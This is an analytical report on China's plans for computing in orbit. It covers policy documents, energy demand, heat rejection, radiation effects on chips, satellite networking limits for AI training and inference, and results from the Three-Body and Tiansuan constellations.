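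CNSA also uses "orderly" with a different emphasis, mostly on safety. The plan calls for research, development and production to be "safe and orderly" by 2027. It provides for compulsory insurance and for inspections from the factory to the end of a satellite's life, and suggests that operators might pay deposits to ensure they bring dead satellites down. MIIT's officials were probably thinking of wasted investment, while CNSA's were probably thinking of falling rockets and debris. A company with a large computing constellation would have to satisfy both agencies.

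CNSA's plan expires midway through the five-year period. If the agency's feasibility study goes well, a successor plan would be an obvious place to name computing in orbit for the first time.

### The sector plan that names it

In April, China Electronics News reported from a government press conference that a batch of national plans for particular fields would appear in the first half of 2026. Xinhua's *China releases 5-year development plan for information, communications sector* (2026) announced the release of MIIT's plan for information and communications on 7 September.

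That plan does mention space computing. A passage on improving computing facilities says that China will "explore" forward-looking research on space computing technology and the cultivation of its ecosystem (探索太空算力技术前瞻研究及生态培育). This covers both the research that Zhang mentioned and the ecosystem that Zhao mentioned, but "explore" is more cautious than the verbs either official used. The sector plan uses the same verb, *tansuo* (探索), for providing network coverage from stratospheric airships and solar-powered drones.

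Five months after the speech, space computing had a place in a formal plan, but the commitment to it was no stronger. The ministry has to monitor the plan's progress and assess it halfway through, but a promise to "explore" space computing is easy to keep. The plan's 13 main indicators include no number for space computing, and the box of computing projects that follows the passage doesn't mention it.

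The sector plan sets firmer targets for some of the hardware. By 2030, low-orbit internet satellites should each handle more than 100 gigabits a second and support on-board processing and laser or radio links between satellites. Another box calls for faster development of optical equipment that can carry at least 100 gigabits a second between satellites or to the ground. On a communications satellite, "on-board processing" usually means decoding and routing traffic, not running AI models, but a network of such satellites would supply the high-speed links that a computing constellation needs.

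The table sets the three plans against the four difficulties that Zhao listed in April, with launch added.

| | CNSA action plan, November 2025 | Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | MIIT sector plan, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space computing by name | No | No | Once, to "explore" |
| Chips and computers in orbit | "Smart satellites" | General-purpose satellite computers | On-board processing |
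| Links between satellites | Not covered | Not covered | Yes, with speeds |
| Power in orbit | Not covered | High-power energy systems | Not covered |
| Heat in orbit | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Reusable rockets | Yes | Yes, including a heavy rocket | Not covered |

The plan doesn't mention heat, which engineers at the April conference treated as one of the hardest problems. A team planning for large computers in orbit would have found it hard to leave out. The omission suggests that the drafters were thinking about satellites in general, for which heat is a familiar and manageable problem. Work on heat may still be funded, since plans at this level can't list every component.

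Several of Zhao's promises are also missing from his ministry's plan. The plan does not mention radiation-resistant chips. Zhao wanted to support processing data in orbit for emergency communications, but for these the plan relies on satellite internet, base stations in the stratosphere and at least 2,000 "super base stations" on the ground. Its list of fields that need technical standards includes satellite internet and computing networks but not space computing, although Xinhua reported in April that the ministry would gradually establish standards for it. The plan does allow for new standards bodies in future fields "at the appropriate time". The ministry may put the missing items in a separate policy on space computing, which Zhao said it was considering.

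Money is another reason to expect a slow start. Ehangzhou's *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (2026) puts the sector's planned investment at 3.8 trillion yuan ($566 billion). The sector plan gives 3.7 trillion yuan for the previous five years, so the total will rise by less than 3 per cent. These figures cover telecoms operators and the larger internet companies, and may leave out much of what satellite companies spend. With little extra investment, the companies have to help raise AI computing capacity sixfold, and the plan sets aside none of that added capacity for orbit.

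## Can orbit relieve the energy demand of AI computing?

The sixfold growth in AI computing capacity that MIIT projects by 2030 will take a lot of electricity. According to CAICT figures in Yang's April article, Chinese data centres used 196 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2025, 18.1 per cent more than the year before. CAICT expects them to use 500 to 700 TWh in 2030, which would require growth of 21 to 29 per cent a year.

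Other forecasts differ widely. The National Energy Administration's starts lower and ends higher, with 170 TWh in 2025 and about 800 TWh in 2030 (Liao 2026, *去年全国算力中心总用电量1700亿千瓦时*). *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030*, by Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues at the consultancy Rystad Energy, gives only 289 TWh for 2030. It counts only projects that companies have already announced, so its number is closer to a minimum than a forecast. Estimates have also risen fast. In May 2025, People's Daily (2025) published a forecast of just over 400 TWh for 2030.

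Recent consumption figures are inconclusive. In Guangdong, 307 data centres used 18.5 per cent more electricity in the first four months of 2026 than a year earlier, according to a May 2026 Huanqiu report. That growth is slower than CAICT's forecast requires, but consumption at the eight national computing hubs has grown by an average of 39.5 per cent a year for three years.

### How much power China has

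China used 10,368 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to China Information News' *2025年全社会用电量首超10万亿千瓦时* (2026). That was about 494 TWh, or 5 per cent, more than in 2024. CAICT expects data centres to add between 304 and 504 TWh over the five years to 2030. The top of that range is about as much as the whole country added in 2025 alone.

The National Energy Administration expects data centres' share of national electricity consumption to rise from 1.6 to about 6 per cent, which implies that they would account for about a fifth of the growth in demand. This growth matters for grid planning, but it doesn't mean China is running out of electricity.

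The argument for orbit is stronger in the United States, where much of it originated. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), an engineering study from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, cites estimates that American data centres used 176 TWh in 2023 and will use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028. That is similar to the Chinese demand, but China uses more than twice as much electricity overall (Xinhua, *China's power consumption hits 10-trln-kWh milestone in 2025*, 2026). Turyshev argues that the American bottleneck is often the wait for grid connections, transmission lines and equipment, and he warns that applying his economic comparison elsewhere requires local figures.

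China's problem is more about location, and the "East Data, West Computing" programme has had some success in bringing computing and clean power together. Liao reports that new data centres in Horinger in Inner Mongolia and Qingyang in Gansu get over 80 per cent of their electricity from green sources. In May 2026 two government departments issued rules that let wind and solar plants supply several users directly over dedicated lines, with computing facilities among those given priority. The plants need these customers because wind and solar made up 80 per cent of new generating capacity in 2025 and the grid has trouble absorbing their output.

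China's energy planning now includes computing. In June the National Energy Administration released the first national energy plan to include the term "computing power", according to Dialogue Earth's *Computing power features in China’s new-energy plan*. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) reports that MIIT's programme includes direct green power and the joint planning of generation, grids, demand and storage. These measures can start with existing equipment.

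Free electricity would also save little compared with the cost of building a data centre. Van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, a paper from Eindhoven University of Technology, estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre on the ground costs $35–60 billion to build and uses about $0.6 billion of energy a year. Over the five years that a satellite in low orbit typically lasts, the energy would cost about $3 billion, or 5 to 9 per cent of the construction cost. Chinese prices differ, but energy would have to cost far more relative to construction for free electricity alone to justify moving computing into orbit.

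### Near-constant sunlight

Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts to every square metre that faces the Sun. No clouds block it, and in the right orbit there is almost no night. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), a paper on Google's plans for orbital computing, estimates that a solar panel in orbit can receive up to eight times as much energy per year as one on the ground at middle latitudes.

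The right orbit is a "dawn-dusk" one, in which the satellite passes near both poles and follows the line between day and night. The plane of this orbit turns once a year to keep facing the Sun. Turyshev calculates that a satellite in an ordinary orbit at 550 kilometres can spend up to 36 minutes of each 95-minute circuit in the Earth's shadow. To keep its computers running through the shadow, it would need batteries and, by his formula, about two-thirds more solar panel to charge them. The batteries would also go through tens of thousands of partial charges over a mission of several years.

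A satellite that follows the line between day and night passes over ground in twilight, so this orbit suits computing better than photography. Many satellites that process their own images will need other orbits, where they regularly pass through Earth's shadow. The best case for solar power in orbit therefore applies mainly to orbital data centres.

Wang Hongzhi, who heads the National Energy Administration, said that computing equipment needs very steady power because even small deviations in voltage or frequency can corrupt data or damage machines. Wind and solar plants on the ground can provide that only with storage or other generators behind them. A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit has constant light, so it can power AI computing with little storage, and it needs no land or grid connection. But it has to carry its own generating equipment. Peng Fujun, chief executive of the company Guidao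 Xingneng (轨道星能), said that gigawatt-scale solar wings would take several launches and assembly in orbit, according to Yang's *构建“天地一张算力网” 仍需跨越多重技术挑战* (2026).

### Why heat is hard to shed

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat. On the ground, air or water carries the heat away, but a satellite in a vacuum can lose it only as infrared radiation from its surfaces. Li Hongge, a professor at Beihang University, said that an ordinary AI chip in orbit would burn out within minutes without a dedicated cooling system, and that such a system makes the satellite bulkier and heavier.

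The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the rate at which a surface radiates:

P = ε × σ × A × T⁴

Here P is the power in watts, A the radiating area in square metres and T the temperature in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). The emissivity ε measures how well the surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator, and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸.

Li Jie of CAICT counted the "deep cold" of space as a resource, but it helps cooling only to a limited extent. Empty space is only about 3 kelvin, so it sends almost no heat back to a satellite, but the satellite can still lose heat only as fast as its surface radiates it. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a surface at 300 kelvin (27 °C) with an emissivity of 0.9 sheds about 413 watts per square metre. If space were at absolute zero, that figure would rise by only about one part in a hundred million.

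A satellite whose equipment uses one megawatt (1,000 kilowatts) needs about 2,450 square metres of solar panel, if the cells convert 30 per cent of the light and so produce about 408 watts per square metre. It must also radiate that megawatt as heat. At 413 watts per square metre, this takes about 2,420 square metres of surface, or a flat radiator of about 1,200 square metres that radiates from both sides.

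This calculation leaves out losses and the heat the radiator absorbs from the Sun, the Earth and the rest of the spacecraft. Turyshev includes both. His satellite delivers one megawatt to the computers and uses another 25 per cent for pumps, power conversion, steering and communications. His panels yield 300 watts per square metre when new, and he sizes them to allow for ageing. The last column below applies his assumptions to a radiator at 300 kelvin.

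| For one megawatt | Simple calculation | Turyshev, ideal conditions | Turyshev, base case | Base case, cooler radiator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiator temperature | 300 K | 350 K | 350 K | 300 K |
| Solar panel | 2,450 m² | 4,400 m² | 5,640 m² | 5,640 m² |
| Radiating surface | 2,420 m² | 1,920 m² | 2,500 m² | 6,200 m² |
| Size of a two-sided radiator | 1,210 m² | 960 m² | 1,250 m² | 3,100 m² |

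A realistic radiator is therefore about two and a half times as large as the simple one at the same temperature. Turyshev keeps his radiator small by running it at 350 kelvin, or 77 °C. Because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, running it 35 degrees hotter would cut the ideal area by almost a third. But the chips are always hotter than the radiator that cools them, and *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) notes that hotter chips don't last as long, leak more current and have less margin for timing errors.

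A large radiator creates other difficulties. Pumps have to move coolant between the chips and a radiator many metres away, and the power they use becomes heat. A larger radiator is also more likely to be hit by debris. The chance of completing a mission without a puncture falls exponentially with area, so designers have to divide the radiator into sections that they can shut off separately. The mass also adds to the launch cost. In Turyshev's base case, the radiator weighs 12.5 tonnes, the solar array 16.9 tonnes, and the complete satellite between 34 and 59 tonnes.

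### "No energy-hungry cooling"

Xie Lina's claim that orbital computers need no energy-intensive air or water cooling is partly right. They need no chillers or cooling towers, and they evaporate no water. It is less clear how much energy this saves. China Mobile, the state telecoms company, says cooling uses nearly half the electricity of a very large computing cluster, and *Revolutionizing Wireless Communications with Space Data Centers* (2026) puts the share for data centres at about 58 per cent.

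Those shares are far too high for the data centres China is now building. The sector plan requires new large ones to use less than 1.2 units of electricity for each unit that reaches the computers, which leaves less than 0.2 units for cooling and everything else. Turyshev's figure for the equivalent overheads on a satellite is 0.25 units. It is an assumption rather than a measurement, but it suggests that moving a modern data centre into orbit would save little or no energy on overheads.

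The sizes in the table support Tsinghua professor Lu Jianhua's warning to settle the heat question before launching. The agenda of Beijing's new space computing innovation centre also supports it, since it includes heat dissipation alongside chips and energy, according to Zhou. Lu also advised against simply adding more satellites, and said China should work on AI chips for orbit and fast links between space and the ground.

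His warning applies less to smaller satellites. Van Berkel thinks radiators without powered cooling could plausibly handle a satellite of 100 kilowatts, a tenth of the size in the example. He calculates that a 40-kilowatt Starlink internet satellite would need 38 square metres of radiating surface at 370 kelvin. Pictures suggest that the real radiators are two to three times smaller, possibly because the satellites produce less heat than he assumes. His estimate also leaves out absorbed heat and the transport of heat from chip to radiator, so it is better evidence that mid-sized satellites can be cooled than that cooling them would be easy.

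Some designers avoid large radiators by spreading the computers out. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) proposes many small nodes, each shedding about 2 kilowatts of heat through a radiator of 2 by 3 metres. Shedding a megawatt would take 500 of these nodes and 3,000 square metres of radiator, close to the figure in the table's most pessimistic column.

*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) goes further and puts the chips between the solar cells and the radiator, in panels of 1 to 4 square metres. The heat then travels almost no distance, and the design needs no pumps. Absorbed sunlight ends up as heat whether or not it first powers a chip, so an ideal black panel that faces the Sun and radiates from both sides settles at about 58 °C either way, which electronics can tolerate. But the design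 is for a 16-megawatt satellite made of thousands of these panels, with nearly every component custom-made, and the paper does not provide the proof Lu asked for.

### What a gigawatt would contribute

A gigawatt, a thousand times the worked example, takes 2.45 square kilometres of solar panel and 1.2 of radiator in the simple calculation. Turyshev's base case needs 5.6 square kilometres of panel. He stresses that the one-megawatt satellite is a unit for calculation and that nobody flies one today. A gigawatt would take 10,000 satellites of 100 kilowatts each, not counting spares and the satellites that relay data to the ground.

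A gigawatt of computers running continuously would use about 8.8 TWh a year. That is between 1.7 and 2.9 per cent of the growth CAICT expects in Chinese data centres' annual electricity use by 2030. The range rises to between 2.1 and 3.5 per cent on a more generous comparison, which counts all the electricity the same computers would need in an efficient building on the ground, including cooling. China's total electricity consumption grew by 8.8 TWh every six or seven days in 2025.

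To absorb all the growth CAICT expects, China would need 35 to 58 gigawatts in orbit, or roughly 350,000 to 575,000 satellites of 100 kilowatts each. Satellites also fail, and at the 10 per cent annual loss Turyshev uses as an illustration, a fleet without replacements would deliver about 79 per cent of its nominal computing over five years. Orbit could in theory supply large amounts of power one day, but it won't noticeably relieve China's data centres during the 15th Five-Year Plan.

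### What radiation does to chips

Fast particles, mostly protons, damage electronics in two ways. Over months and years, they degrade a chip by leaving electric charge in its insulating layers. Engineers call the accumulated exposure the total ionising dose and measure it in rads. A single particle can also cause an immediate fault, such as changing a stored 0 to a 1, crashing the computer or, at worst, destroying a component.

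Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested both effects by putting Google's Trillium TPU, an AI chip, in a proton beam. They estimated that a chip in a dawn-dusk orbit, behind the equivalent of 10 millimetres of aluminium, would receive about 150 rads a year, or 750 over five years. The chip's memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rads, while the other tests still ran correctly at 15,000. The team concluded that an ordinary commercial chip can survive a five-year mission.

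The margin depends on the shield's thickness. Turyshev gives a five-year dose of about 5,000 rads for a similar orbit behind only a few millimetres of aluminium, well above the level at which the memory began to malfunction. A 10-millimetre aluminium shield weighs 27 kilograms per square metre, so shielding adds weight, as cooling does.

Single faults matter more when training a model than when answering requests. In the beam, the Google chip produced a silent error, a wrong result with no warning, about once every 17 rads, which would be about nine a year in orbit. For a chip that answers one request a second, that is roughly one bad answer in three million, which the Google team considers probably acceptable. In training, thousands of chips work on one shared result for weeks. In a cluster of 10,000 chips, the size of the 42 large clusters that China had built by the end of 2025, an error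 would occur about every six minutes.

Software can limit the damage by saving its work at intervals and returning to the last good copy after a fault. Saving more often takes more time but reduces the work lost to each fault. If each of those errors forced a restart and each save took ten seconds, Turyshev's formula would give a best interval of about 85 seconds between saves, with roughly a quarter of the machine's time lost. Since the errors are silent, the software would first have to detect them. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues leave the effect on training for further study.

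Newer chips may not be more robust. *Safe-NEureka* (2026) explains that as transistors shrink, one particle more often flips several bits at once, which is harder to correct than a single wrong bit. In an AI chip, a fault in a shared part such as the scheduler can also spread to many processing units.

MIIT's promised work on radiation-resistant chips would help most with in-orbit processing. Van Berkel rules out hardened chips for orbital data centres because they are expensive, slower and several generations behind. A fire-detection satellite can use an older chip, but an orbital data centre has to compete with data centres on the ground that use the newest chips. Google's results are encouraging for commercial chips, but they come from one American design and don't show how Chinese AI chips would perform.

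### Why training needs close neighbours

Operators typically train a large model by giving each of many groups of chips a copy of the model and a different batch of text. Each group calculates how its copy should change. Before the next step, the groups must combine their results so that every copy changes in the same way, which means the network between them carries an enormous amount of data at every step.

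Van Berkel compares 8,000 racks of computers on the ground with 8,000 satellites of similar power, flying a few hundred metres apart and connected to their neighbours by Starlink-type lasers. He finds that the ground network can carry 28,800 terabytes of data a second between its two halves, while the satellite network can carry 2.25 terabytes a second in a flat formation or 10 in a cube.

Van Berkel's figures allow an estimate for a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). One training step on a million tokens (word fragments) takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ calculations, and the whole machine completes them in about three thousandths of a second. About 12 terabytes of data must then cross the middle of the network, which takes less than a thousandth of a second on the ground but 1.2 to 5.3 seconds in orbit. The satellites' chips would be idle almost all the time, and he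 estimates very roughly that training would cost more than a hundred times as much as on the ground. Larger batches would narrow the gap because the chips would do more work between exchanges.

Faster laser links between satellites would also help. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that commercial links carry 1 to 100 gigabits a second, while a large AI cluster needs about 10,000. They propose to reach this by flying satellites 100 to 200 metres apart, since the light a receiver collects falls with the square of the distance. In the laboratory, they have sent 800 gigabits a second each way over a short path. By van Berkel's numbers, exchanging data would still take several times longer than the calculation, even at 10,000 gigabits a second. Google's example formation of 81 satellites would have a total of about 8 megawatts at 100 kilowatts each, whereas van Berkel estimates that training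 a leading model takes tens of megawatts.

Scattered satellites fall much further short of what training needs. Their links are slower and come and go as the satellites move, and *Satellite Intelligence* (2026) lists stable connections, memory and computing power among the training requirements that low-orbit networks lack. *Space-CIM* (2026) mentions that nanoGPT, a small language model, has been trained on a powerful Nvidia chip in orbit, but that is a far smaller job than training a leading model across thousands of chips.

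Running a trained model is easier, and van Berkel considers it promising if the whole model fits on one satellite. If it doesn't fit, how far apart the satellites can be depends on how engineers divide the work. *Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (Troch, Sanchez-Vital and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods. In the first, one satellite processes the user's request and sends its intermediate results to another, which writes the answer. This transfer happens once per request, so with fast links the two can be up to 1,000 kilometres apart. The second method splits the model's individual layers between satellites, which must exchange data many times for every word fragment. The delays add up, so the satellites have to stay within about a kilometre of each other.

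Turyshev is less optimistic about serving users on the ground. He thinks orbit suits jobs that need a lot of computing and little communication, such as large simulations and video rendering, and he considers interactive services poor candidates. His data limit is still far above what plain text needs. With one laser terminal to the ground, a one-megawatt satellite could exchange about 15 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour of computing, so a written answer that used a whole watt-hour could be 15 megabytes long. Most are a few kilobytes. Weather, gaps in coverage and cost are more serious obstacles for a chatbot than data volume. Turyshev also considers long training runs suitable if the data are already in orbit, but he bases this on traffic with the ground, while Van Berkel's objection concerns traffic between the satellites.

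China Mobile's plans reflect these limits. Yang's June article reports that the company would leave the training and running of large models mainly to data centres on the ground, so most of the electricity demand would stay there. Its satellites would process data collected in space and serve places that ground networks don't reach. When it presented the network in June, the company nonetheless argued that energy use and heat were pushing computing on the ground towards its limits, and it pointed to the sunlight and cold of space.

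## What do real-time processing and wide coverage offer, and what has been shown in orbit?

The two jobs China Mobile would give its satellites match two of the advantages Zhao Ce claimed in April: real-time processing in orbit and wide-area coverage. Both advantages depend on communications at least as much as on computers.

### 360 gigabytes a day

Suppose a satellite contacts ground stations six times a day for eight minutes each, near the middle of the ranges that Zhao Kuibo of Jiusheng Satellite gave, and transmits one gigabit a second. In its 2,880 seconds of daily contact, it can send 2,880 gigabits, or 360 gigabytes. If its camera collects 3.6 terabytes a day, nine-tenths of the data has to stay on board or be deleted.

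The operator could add contact time by building more ground stations, or send the data faster. According to *面向6G 我国完成国内激光通信最高速率无线实验验证* (Gao, 2026), the shortage of radio spectrum limits radio links to between one and ten gigabits a second. At ten gigabits a second, this satellite could send down everything it collected.

Lasers could be much faster. Gao reports that a team led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences' aerospace information institute sent one terabit (1,000 gigabits) a second through turbulent air at a ground station in Miyun, near Beijing. At that speed, the day's 360 gigabytes would take about three seconds to send, and the 100 terabytes a day that Li Chao, chief engineer of the Three-Body constellation, expects from a single satellite would take less than 14 minutes. Both ends of the link were on the ground, and the team has yet to test it in orbit. If it works there, data volume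 will be a much weaker reason to process images on board.

Urgent data would benefit less from laser links. Bad weather disrupts the beam, so Huang Peng, who directs China's remote-sensing ground stations, would use lasers for bulk data that can wait and radio for data that people need quickly. A faster link also doesn't shorten the wait for a satellite's next contact with a ground station.

### Ninety per cent of what?

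Advocates of space computing often say that 90 per cent of satellite data goes to waste, but they don't all mean the same thing. Science and Technology Daily (2025) reported that less than a tenth of valid data can be sent to the ground. Jiang (2026), in *建在太空的人工智能基础设施*, reported Li as saying that 90 per cent is discarded in space because of limited bandwidth and too few, unevenly placed ground stations. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) has a similar figure from Zhejiang Lab's director, Wang Jian, but gives the cause as limited processing on the satellites. *Space-AI computing solutions paving way for faster smart tech development*, a China Daily article from July 2026, reports Li as saying that less than 10 per cent can be "effectively used". In Yang's 2025 article, Zhao Kuibo said that more than 90 per cent of images can't be used immediately after they are taken.

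An on-board computer helps when images are deleted or arrive late, but it does little for archived images that nobody uses. The 90 per cent figure is better read as a slogan about a real bottleneck than as a measurement, because none of these accounts explains how it was calculated.

### What an on-board model saves

The best Chinese figures come from astronomy. Two Three-Body satellites carry X-ray detectors for studying gamma-ray bursts, brief flashes from violent events in deep space. Dai (2026) reports in *活力中国调研行｜把AI送入近地轨道，让算力在星辰间流转* that an AI model on board cut the data sent down roughly 10,000-fold, from hundreds of megabytes a day to tens of kilobytes. Processing time fell from hours to seconds, and the model identified bursts with 99 per cent accuracy.

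But a one-gigabit-per-second link can send a few hundred megabytes in a few seconds. Unless these satellites have a much slower link, data volume wasn't the main obstacle for this instrument. Recognising a burst early is more valuable, since other telescopes have to turn towards it before its afterglow fades. Dai doesn't report how soon astronomers on the ground received the results.

Checking photographs for cloud is one of the simplest uses of real-time processing. Yao Kelu, who is in charge of Three-Body's models, said operators used to learn that cloud had spoiled a picture only after downloading it, and then had to schedule another pass (Zhejiang Online, 2026, *双星发射！三体计算星座加速组网*). A model on the satellite can now stop the task and plan another attempt. This saves a download and perhaps several hours, and requires little analysis of the picture.

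More ambitious models carry more risk. If a satellite sends only alerts and deletes its images, nobody can check them later for fires the model missed or use them to answer other questions. A model that wrongly flags 1 per cent of 10,000 images a day also produces 100 false alarms for someone to check, probably by requesting a piece of each image. Sending a small cut-out with each alert is therefore a sensible compromise that still saves nearly all the bandwidth.

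### What laser links add

Laser links between satellites mainly reduce the wait for a ground station, and relaying an alert this way adds very little delay. Even an alert sent halfway round the world would take only about 0.07 seconds to travel, plus the time each satellite needs to forward it.

Round-the-clock contact with the ground is difficult because it takes many satellites. If each has 48 minutes of contact a day, as in the example, 12 linked satellites have at most 9.6 hours between them, leaving more than 14 hours when none has a station in view. Covering the whole day would take at least 30 satellites, and more in practice because some contacts overlap. Adding ground stations or using another operator's would reduce the number.

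Neighbouring satellites also need a clear line of sight to each other. Twelve satellites spaced evenly around one orbit at an altitude of 500 kilometres would be about 3,600 kilometres apart, and the beam between neighbours would pass about 270 kilometres above the Earth's surface. With only eight satellites, the Earth would block the beam.

Links between the satellites don't increase the total data the group can send to the ground. Twelve satellites, each limited to 360 gigabytes a day, can send only 4.3 terabytes a day in total. A satellite with excess data can send it through another that has spare contact time with the ground, but if they all collect more than they can send, the operator still needs on-board processing or faster downlinks.

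### Which hours become seconds?

The officials and experts in Ma's April article expected processing time to fall from several hours to seconds. The table gives a test of this for a 10-gigabyte picture of a fire, based on the satellite with six contacts a day and the assumption that those contacts are evenly spaced.

| Step | Raw image sent down | Processed on board | Processed on board, with a laser path to a station |
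|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite passes over the fire | Minutes to hours | No change | No change |
| Software detects the fire | After the image arrives | Seconds | Seconds |
| Wait for a ground station | About 2 hours on average | About 2 hours on average | Under a second |
| Transmission to the ground | 80 seconds, plus any queue | Under a thousandth of a second | Under a thousandth of a second |
| People check and respond | Needed | Needed | Needed |

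The claim is plausible for processing, which is all that Ma's wording covers. Readers are likely to take it as the time until somebody on the ground knows about the fire, but in that sense the claim holds only in the last column. Even there, the time is measured from when a satellite takes the picture, not from when the fire starts.

The longest delay could be the wait for a satellite to pass overhead. Li estimates that about 1,000 satellites, the size Three-Body is meant to reach around 2032, could revisit any point on Earth roughly every three minutes. By simple proportion, 100 well-spread satellites would do so about every half hour, and 12 about every four hours. The wait would be longer if some satellites lacked a suitable camera or were busy with other tasks.

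A request from the ground for a particular image also has to wait until the satellite is in contact. One way to avoid this delay is to have satellites select their targets automatically. Di Fengping, president of the satellite company 椭圆时空, told China Securities Journal that the company's satellites can respond to events without a plan made in advance. That would help with unexpected events, provided the satellite is in the right place and can recognize them.

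One of two satellites launched on 24 July 2026 carries AI weather models that make forecasts on board. Wang Zhi, who heads Three-Body's overall technical group, told Zhejiang Online that the satellite could in theory send down a forecast each time it passed over China. The full forecast still has to wait for a pass, but the team put basic values such as pressure, temperature and rainfall into the telemetry, the small stream of data a satellite sends about its own condition, so that they can be returned immediately. Forecasting time is expected to fall from hours to minutes. The Zhejiang Online report does not compare the accuracy of these forecasts with that of ordinary ones.

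In Yang's 2025 article, Cheng Nan of the satellite maker MinoSpace also promised results in minutes, from a planned constellation with on-board AI and fast links. Minutes seem a better general expectation than seconds.

Faster computing can also be mistaken for an advantage of being in orbit. In China Daily's *AI heads to space as orbital computing gathers momentum* (2026), Joe Yaffe of the American company Cowboy Space said the time needed for a weather-data task had fallen from 12 hours to 35 seconds. The company ran that test on the ground, in a simulated space environment, so being in orbit can't have caused the improvement. A data centre with the same chips and software could presumably match it.

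### Three-Body's first year and a half

Most of the published Chinese results come from the Three-Body constellation. Its first 12 satellites went into orbit on 14 May 2025, about 500 kilometres up. The Chengdu company ADA Space (also written ADAspace) built them. Its satellites typically have a design life of three to five years, according to its draft prospectus, published by the Hong Kong stock exchange (HKEX, 2026). The first 12 could therefore need replacing between 2028 and 2030, before the constellation reaches its planned size.

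The satellites' combined computing power is usually given as 5 POPS, or 5 quadrillion operations a second. This is probably a sum of chip ratings, not a measurement. Zhejiang Daily (2025) reported the same figure a month after the launch as what the satellites would provide once linked, and it hasn't changed since. The most powerful satellite is rated at 744 trillion operations a second, and the average is about 417 trillion. The total is about 1/376,000 of the AI computing capacity China had on the ground in March 2026, though the two figures may count operations at different levels of precision.

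Linking the satellites into a network has been slower. Jiang's article calls the constellation the first to link a whole orbit of satellites, but it reports links among only six of the 12, with three of them sharing a task. Zhejiang Daily says the laser equipment was upgraded from 10 to 100 gigabits a second. At the higher speed, a 10-gigabyte picture would take 0.8 seconds to send to a neighbouring satellite. Later reports on the tests give the number of linked satellites but not the speed achieved in orbit.

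The most relevant test for fire-fighting was on 12 November 2025, when the constellation found a fire in north-west China during routine photography and marked the burning spots and the extent of the smoke (China Youth Daily, 2026, *三体计算星座：让算力乘着卫星上天*). Dai adds that the model classified it as burning straw. This is good evidence that the model can recognise a fire without being alerted to it first. Neither report gives the time the alert reached the ground or mentions whether anyone acted on it, so the test doesn't show that the system is better than the existing way of reporting straw fires.

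The same month, a remote-sensing model surveyed infrastructure over 189 square kilometres of the north-west and identified stadiums and bridges under heavy snow, according to EHangzhou's *China demonstrates AI computing power in outer space with satellite network breakthrough* (2026). That area would fit in a square less than 14 kilometres on a side, so the survey tested the model's ability to recognise structures rather than to cover a wide area.

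The fullest test of the network came on 6 February 2026, when three satellites worked together to monitor water. According to China Youth Daily, a sensor collected the data, one satellite processed them and sent them over a link to another, a model there analysed them, and the result went to the ground. The model found the water even though its surface had frozen. A fire alert would need the same steps, but the newspaper doesn't give a time for any of them.

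| Three-Body | Reported from orbit | Rated capacity or target |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 12 from May 2025, two more from July 2026 | About 100 by 2027, about 1,000 by 2032 |
| Computing | Various models run | 5 POPS now, 1,000 POPS at full size |
| Links | Six satellites linked, three on a shared task | Lasers of 100 gigabits a second |
| Models | 20 by July 2026, the largest with 8 billion parameters | Up to 140 billion parameters on one satellite |
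| Storage | No test results | 30 terabytes across the first 12 |

Storage may be tighter than the 30-terabyte total suggests. Each satellite has an average of 2.5 terabytes, which a camera producing Li's 100 terabytes a day would fill in 36 minutes. The present satellites presumably collect far less, but future ones with such a camera would have to process and delete images almost as fast as they took them.

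The number of models grew from 10 in February to 11 in late May and 20 by July. Jiang reports that the team can install or update a model in orbit within two days. Although that is quick for a satellite, it is slow in an emergency, so the model for a given kind of disaster needs to be on board beforehand.

EHangzhou's February article overstates the constellation's eventual capacity by a factor of 100. It gives 100 quintillion operations a second, but the lab's target is 1,000 POPS, which is one quintillion. The error probably comes from mistranslating the Chinese *bai yi yi* (百亿亿), which literally means "a hundred times a hundred million times a hundred million", or one quintillion.

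The claims for the Chinese AI chip on one of the July satellites were also premature. An executive at 云尖信息, a technology company that helped develop the satellite, said the mission had verified that the chip worked reliably in orbit. Zhejiang Online published the claim less than 12 hours after the launch. The chip may have switched on and run correctly, but it takes months to establish that a chip is reliable in orbit.

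Three-Body may also have lost its claim to be the most powerful constellation of its kind. On 14 October 2026, ADA Space launched eight more satellites, six of which carry computers from the Shanghai company Dongfang Tiansuan (东方天算, 2026). The company rates each at a peak of about 2 petaflops (2 quadrillion calculations a second), with 16 terabytes of storage. On paper, those six have more than twice the computing power of Three-Body's first 12. The company's statement, published the day after the launch, includes no results from orbit.

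Wang Jian told reporters in July that there was no hurry to identify applications, because the value of infrastructure lies in what others invent with it, as happened with electricity. This is a reasonable defence of a research project, but the tests so far demonstrate the satellites' capabilities without showing a need for them.

### Tiansuan's cloud service

The Tiansuan constellation is older and closer to offering a regular service. Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications started it in 2021, and Xinhua's *China's space-based computing cloud starts regular in-orbit services* (2026) reports 16 satellites and seven ground stations. In August 2026 the university announced that its space computing cloud had begun regular operation. Users submit a task, and the system installs it on a satellite, runs and monitors it, and returns the results.

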